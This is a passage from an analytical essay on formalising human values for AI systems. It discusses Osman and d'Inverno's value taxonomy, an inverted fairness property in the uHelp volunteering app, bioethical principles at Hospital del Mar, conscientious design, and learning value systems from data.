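A member meets this condition by asking for help more often than she offers it. The function for the degree of satisfaction has the same fault, because it rises as the ratio of requests to offers climbs above 1 and turns negative when the ratio falls below 1. If the designers set the maximum ratio at 5, a member who asks ten times and offers twice gets the top score of 1, while a member who asks twice and offers ten times gets −0.8.

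The same condition and function appear in the earlier draft that Osman and d'Inverno posted online in May 2023, in their February 2026 revision of it, and in their longer paper of February 2024, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, so this is not a misprint in the conference proceedings. The descriptions in words are the right way round, however. *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of limiting a member's requests to 125% of the help they have given, which is what the single mothers had in mind.

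Inverting the fraction would correct its direction. It would also give the lowest score to a member who asks for help but has never offered any, whereas the printed fraction is undefined for that member because it divides by zero. The example would still need a rule for combining members' scores, since community-wide totals can hide an imbalance. If half the members only ask and half only offer, the total requests and offers may still be equal.

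The mistake is in the example and does not undermine the taxonomy, but it shows a weakness in the method. Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to agree on the abstract labels and engineers to write the properties, so a single mother who had approved "balanced give and take" would have to read the inequality to find out that it favoured greedy members. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2020) proposes that a formal model of a value should bear a reasonable relation to that value, and that everyone the model affects should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it. Trying out each property on a few imaginary members, as above, would be an easy way to apply that standard.

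### Do only results count?

A volunteer group, like the auction site with its target for newcomers, could reach a good result by bad means, such as lying to people about who was available. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that, by using properties, they may seem to judge behaviour only by its outcome. They encourage that reading in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* by arguing that if an outcome upholds a value, then the behaviour that produced it is aligned with that value, and so is the process that selected the behaviour.

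They reply that a property can also attach to an action, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. The reply is sound, but engineers would need a more expressive formal language to write such a property. Most of the uHelp examples need only counts of requests, offers and tasks, while a ban on lying needs a language that can refer to particular actions and express prohibition. Osman and d'Inverno allow deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as one option. To check that someone has never lied, the program must also keep a record of past actions, or a lie would stop counting once its effects had faded. It must also be able to recognize a lie. An app can count cancelled offers of help, but it cannot easily tell whether a volunteer who cancelled, saying their child was sick, was telling the truth.

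The simple average is another obstacle because it lets good results make up for forbidden actions. If honesty is one of four equally important properties, a group that lies but fully satisfies the other three scores 0.75, while an honest group that half-satisfies those three scores 0.625. An absolute ban would need to override the average, much as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' limits rule out any plan that leaves a village without water. Osman and d'Inverno could add such a rule without abandoning the taxonomy, because the general version of the model permits other ways of combining the properties.

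### Firefighters and doctors

uHelp's users arrived at fairness through discussion, but firefighters and doctors already had values that their institutions had chosen. With firefighters, the work so far concerns training. Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, argue that traditional training often leaves firefighters poorly prepared for conflicts between values in an emergency. They propose a conceptual framework for building a department's values into simulated incidents.

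The work at Hospital del Mar is more detailed. It uses four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice (treating patients fairly). The VALAWAI project funds the work, and in its notice of the project, the Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022) put its and the hospital's share of the grant at nearly €950,000. D'Inverno and Osman describe the collaboration in their joint papers, but d'Inverno is not an author of the two papers that give most of the detail.

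In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues began with the hospital's scale of treatment intensity, which has five levels, from treatment without limits to comfort care at the end of life. Because the hospital had no suitable data, the team started a small collection of past cases. Each entry describes the patient, the actions open to the doctors, what changed as a result, and whether each action promoted or demoted seven values: the four principles, cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

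One entry concerns a frail 73-year-old with less than six months to live. The hospital had placed the patient on level 4, for symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable. The doctors who compiled the case judged that this promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. They also concluded that the patient should have been on level 3. The team planned to develop software that would learn from such cases or reason about them, and expected the shortage of data to be a major difficulty.

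*User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes several months of discussions with three doctors in 2023 and 2024 about how to turn the principles into formulas. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the team compares the patient's condition before and after treatment on measures such as frailty, independence and discomfort, and adds up the changes. If high discomfort counts as 3 and low discomfort as 1, a treatment that takes a patient from high to low contributes 2. The team describes the equations for these two principles as clear, but it settled only their general form and a list of thirteen possible variables, not how much each change should count.

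Autonomy is an example of a value measured by judging actions. The doctors identified three norms: inform patients about the effects of accepting or refusing a treatment, unless they prefer not to know; respect their wishes; and do not coerce or persuade them. Each norm scores 1 if the staff respected it and 0 if they did not. The medical team has to supply these scores, because no program can reliably judge from a conversation whether a doctor put pressure on a patient. The researchers suggest adding the scores with weights, which again lets respect for one norm compensate for violating another. If the staff fully informed a patient and then coerced them, the case would still add to the autonomy score.

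Justice has no norms yet, even though the three doctors whom Osman and d'Inverno consulted all ranked it as the most important of the four principles at their hospital, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who hold that the principles have no fixed order and that clinicians should weigh them in each case. For example, an urgent operation with a small risk may justify putting beneficence ahead of non-maleficence. A value taxonomy can represent this by changing the importances with the context, but then someone has to supply new numbers for almost every patient.

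Because the work was going slowly, the team designed a larger study. Doctors and nurses would judge how well the treatment of invented patients fitted each principle, and a program would search for the formula that best matched their answers. The same questionnaire could then go to other hospitals and countries to see whether medical staff there mean the same thing by beneficence. For justice, the researchers would first look for norms that the staff could recognize, and would do this while preparing the cases.

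## Should values come from the people affected or be learned from data?

The planned hospital study would ask staff for their judgements and then have a program learn a formula from the answers. Most research on value alignment relies mainly on either asking people or learning from data. Conscientious design, a method d'Inverno developed with Noriega, Verhagen and Padget, relies on asking. An online institution's stakeholders (the people who use, build, own or are affected by it) choose its values and revise them for as long as it runs.

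### Choosing values by design

The method builds on value-sensitive design, in which designers use workshops and studies to find out what the people a technology affects care about. *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) adds three categories to guide the search. Thoroughness covers technical quality, such as reliability and security. Mindfulness covers how the system affects individual users, including its effects on their privacy and its demands on their attention. Responsibility covers obligations to the system's users, its owner and outsiders, such as accountability and legal liability.

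The categories work better as a checklist than as a classification because they overlap. Accessibility appears under both thoroughness and mindfulness in the 2021 work. In their 2016 manifesto, Noriega and colleagues put privacy under responsibility in one place and mindfulness in another.

Once the stakeholders have chosen a value, they decide which behaviour or measurements would count as evidence of it. The designers can then promote the value by building a constraint into the software, writing a norm, or giving people information that may change their decisions. To promote balanced give and take, for example, uHelp could block a member's requests, limit them by a rule, or show her how much help she has given and received. The stakeholders then measure the results and repeat the process.

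The online game League of Legends is an example of a system whose users don't choose its values. The company that runs it first let selected players judge complaints about abusive teammates. It later switched to automated penalties, which critics found opaque, and then to a system in which teammates reward each other for good conduct. Noriega and colleagues object that the company still decides what counts as honourable, while the players only supply the ratings.

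Institutions sometimes have good reasons to set values from above. Hospital del Mar took its four principles from the medical profession, and few patients would want each ward to decide for itself whether to avoid harm. Even so, the hospital's doctors added three more values once the researchers began talking to them.

### Three tests for a rule

Noriega and colleagues (2023) propose assessing a system's rules by whether they achieve the agreed goals, whether their costs and side effects are reasonable compared with those of other rules, and whether each stakeholder finds them acceptable. Stakeholders judge acceptability by their own values and measures instead of the agreed ones.

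Suppose a group of single parents wants at least 80% of its members to help someone every three months. It adopts a rule that Osman and d'Inverno give as an example, which limits a member's requests to 125% of the help that member has given. The first test is to count how many members now help someone every three months. If 83% do, the rule has worked.

The second test would show that a new member cannot ask for help, because her limit is 125% of the help she has given, and she has given none. A parent with a newborn may also reach her limit just when she most needs support. Showing members their own balance would be the better rule if it also brought the figure to 80%.

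On the third test, a parent who cares more about solidarity than reciprocity might reject any limit, while the app's owner might worry about losing newcomers. This test is the most valuable because it can show that people dislike the agreed goal itself. But Noriega and colleagues do not explain how to combine these people's judgments, or what should happen if the owner and builders accept a rule that the users reject.

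### What the uHelp meetings produced

uHelp is the best example in this research of users choosing values, but the published account gives few details of how they did so. Osman and d'Inverno say that the single parents came from Barcelona's Association of Monoparental Families, but not how many took part, when, what they were asked or how they settled disagreements. For the community that supports older people, they do not make clear whether any older people took part or others spoke for them.

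The 2016 manifesto had already used uHelp as an example, with an imagined community of single-parent families that held six values: solidarity, reciprocity, involvement, safety, privacy and trust. Noriega and colleagues explained involvement by saying that old people may want to help. The later definition of fairness, however, assumes that older people will mostly ask for help and that others will provide it. Only older people can say whether they would accept this or find it patronizing.

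The manifesto also describes a full cycle for uHelp's norms, in which members would agree on a norm in ordinary language and software would translate it into a formal rule, update the app and enforce it. The researchers planned tools for arguing about changes and simulating their effects. Users had already field-tested a prototype of the app, but the manifesto does not report a community completing this cycle. Osman and d'Inverno still describe a vote by uHelp's users on their values as something "one can imagine". CSIC's *uHelp* (2024), a sheet offering the app for licensing, advertises the app's handling of trust and privacy but does not mention members choosing values or norms.

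### When people disagree

In conscientious design, Noriega and colleagues assume consensus on the values, the goals, how to measure those goals, the effects of each rule and the criteria for alignment. Noriega and Plaza make a similar assumption in *Four Settings and a Proposal* about a traffic system whose stakeholders include residents who want quiet streets and manufacturers who want to sell more cars.

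Osman and d'Inverno are less optimistic in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. They say that groups usually have no clear consensus on values, and they treat this as a major research challenge. This seems much closer to the truth, since even three friends choosing a restaurant may disagree about how to weigh price against distance.

Noriega and colleagues make agreement somewhat easier by using a minimum acceptable level for each goal. Residents and manufacturers don't have to agree on the ideal amount of traffic if they can both accept a limit on noise and a minimum number of journeys. This works only if some arrangement meets both conditions. If the noise limit allows fewer journeys than the manufacturers will accept, at least one group's condition won't be met.

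One alternative is to calculate a compromise. Osman and d'Inverno recommend a method by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022), which combines individual value systems according to a chosen ethical principle. The method is based on a family of distance measures controlled by a number p. In the simplest case, n people give a value importances x₁ to xₙ, and the program looks for the collective importance c that minimizes:

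Σᵢ |xᵢ − c|ᵖ

Suppose five parents rate reciprocity at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows the result for three choices of p, and what would happen if the fifth parent exaggerated and answered −1.

| p | What the program minimizes | Result | Result if the fifth parent says −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total distance from everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | The total squared distance | 0.7 | 0.48 |
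| Infinity | The distance from the most dissatisfied person | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The first row, at the utilitarian end, gives the median, so the dissenting parent has no effect on it. The last row, at the egalitarian end, gives weight to her view but also lets her turn the whole group against reciprocity by exaggerating. The choice between them can't be made mathematically, so the group still has to agree on p, or someone has to choose it for them.

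A harder problem arises when people mean different things by the same word. If half the members think fairness means give and take and the other half think it means sharing tasks evenly, averaging gives both properties an importance of 0.5, and the app would enforce a mixture that nobody asked for. Osman and d'Inverno recognize that existing methods combine the importance of values but not whole taxonomies, and they list combining taxonomies as future work.

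They also suggest helping people reach agreement through argument and negotiation. As evidence that this can work, they cite research on water policy in which deliberation about values helped with conflicts of interest. Osman describes related work with Montes and Sierra in which software agents examine a norm from the point of view of other agents' values before negotiating over it.

Osman and d'Inverno suggest that agents could persuade others to change their value systems, which might make new agreements possible. This proposal needs more caution. People do this to each other in ordinary politics, but an app that did it to its users could easily become an example of what the 2016 manifesto calls hidden agency, which conscientious design is partly meant to prevent. A system has hidden agency when it has effects that its owner can exploit without the users being fully aware of them.

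People who still disagree can leave. That is a reasonable solution for a parent who can switch to another app, but not for a patient in the only hospital nearby.

### Learning fairness from what people do

A community could have a program infer its values instead of meeting to discuss them. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act to maximise some unknown reward, and searches for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning takes pairs of outcomes or sequences of actions, each marked with the one someone preferred, and fits a reward that gives the preferred one a higher score.

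For uHelp, a program could try to learn members' values from the app's records alone. Suppose volunteers usually answer Ana, who often helps others, and ignore Berta, who rarely does. The program might infer that members value reciprocity. But volunteers may answer Ana because she lives closer, asks for easier favours or has more friends. The last reason is quite likely because the app, as CSIC explains, looks for volunteers according to the requester's requirements for trust and friendship. The program could therefore learn who is popular and treat that as fairness.

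More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the single parents' case, a community where too many members only ask for help would also have records full of the behaviour it wanted to change.

Asking members which of two months of activity was fairer would avoid some of these problems, but it would take more of their time, and the answers would still mix different ideas of fairness. If a program fits a single formula to everyone's ratings by minimizing squared error, the result moves towards the average, as in the middle row of the table, and the members have adopted a way of combining their ratings without discussing it.

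They would also find the result harder to correct. If a member objects to a written limit of 125%, the group can discuss the number and change it. But a learned reward may consist of thousands of numbers with no separate meanings. She can still point to a bad decision, but the engineers may have to collect more examples and retrain the program without knowing what else will change.

Learning from data has a large advantage when nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. For example, uHelp's taxonomy includes the idea that harder tasks deserve more reward, but has no test for it. Sitting overnight with a confused relative is more demanding than lending a blender, yet a count of requests weights them equally. A language model trained on people's ratings of such requests could probably tell them apart. A general chatbot constantly needs this ability because its users can ask about anything.

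Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare answers, and some also use written principles. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. Anyone can read and criticize the principles, which brings the method closer to the Barcelona approach. The approaches still differ because the company has the final say over the text, much as the game company does over honour, and because a principle such as "be honest" does not come with a property that a program can measure.

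Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards which values a model expresses. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identifies 3,307 values in Claude's real conversations and sorts them into a four-level taxonomy with five broad domains at the top. Practical values and epistemic ones (those about knowledge and reasoning) are the most prominent. All of Schwartz's values seem to have an equivalent in the taxonomy, but it also includes "logical coherence", a kind of value that few of the human frameworks in the comparison contain. The taxonomy looks a little like Osman and d'Inverno's graph, but it describes what a trained model did rather than what a community wants.

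### Learning values that people can read

Some researchers try to keep the advantages of learning while producing an explicit result. In the hospital study, for example, the doctors could read the formula the program found and reject it if it made no medical sense.

Holgado-Sánchez, who worked on the earlier drought example, and three colleagues tackle a more general version in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of value labels and try to learn two things. The first is what each value means, in the form of a reward for how well an action in a given state serves it. The second is each agent's value system, in the form of weights on those rewards. An agent with k values gets the total reward:

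R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + … + wₖrₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, rᵢ is the reward for value i and wᵢ is that value's weight. The formula is close to Osman and d'Inverno's alignment score, but it uses rewards instead of satisfied properties and weights instead of importances. In both, good results on one value can make up for bad results on another.

The formula also shows why behaviour alone is not enough to separate what a value means from how much it matters. Doubling r₁ and halving w₁ leaves the total unchanged, so an agent would act in the same way. An observer could not tell whether it cared moderately about a large gain in fairness or strongly about a small one. Fixing the scale of each reward, or asking people to compare outcomes on one value at a time, helps to distinguish the two.

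Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their algorithms in two simulations. One is a firefighting scenario, where the meaning of the values is especially hard to learn. The other involves choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, which is difficult because the values are correlated. If the quickest route usually also uses the least fuel, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares more about saving time or fuel.

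The simulations suit a first test of the method, but they leave out much of what makes people difficult to learn from. The model assumes that values mainly guide an agent's behaviour, but a uHelp volunteer may ignore a request because she is tired or has lost her phone. Someone must also supply the labels, so the method cannot replace the meeting at which a community decides that fairness matters.

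### People correcting a program's proposals

Osman and d'Inverno favour combining the two approaches. Their doctors were willing to name and rank values, but Osman and d'Inverno think expecting every user of an app to specify a taxonomy's links, importances and formal properties would be too demanding. An AI system could instead propose a taxonomy based on past interactions, and people could approve or reject parts of it. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* likewise argues that identifying people's values and priorities requires both human and artificial intelligence.

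This division of labour is sensible, and it would let a community benefit from data without treating its past behaviour as its ideal. But whether it works depends on what people see when they give their approval. Osman and d'Inverno expect ordinary users to understand a taxonomy broadly but not in detail, and the give-and-take property went wrong in the details.

A program could make the details easier to check by presenting cases instead of formulas. It might show the parents five imaginary members and which of them could ask for help under a proposed rule. Most people would notice if the app turned away a mother on her first day, though few would spot that problem by reading "requests may not exceed 125% of help given".
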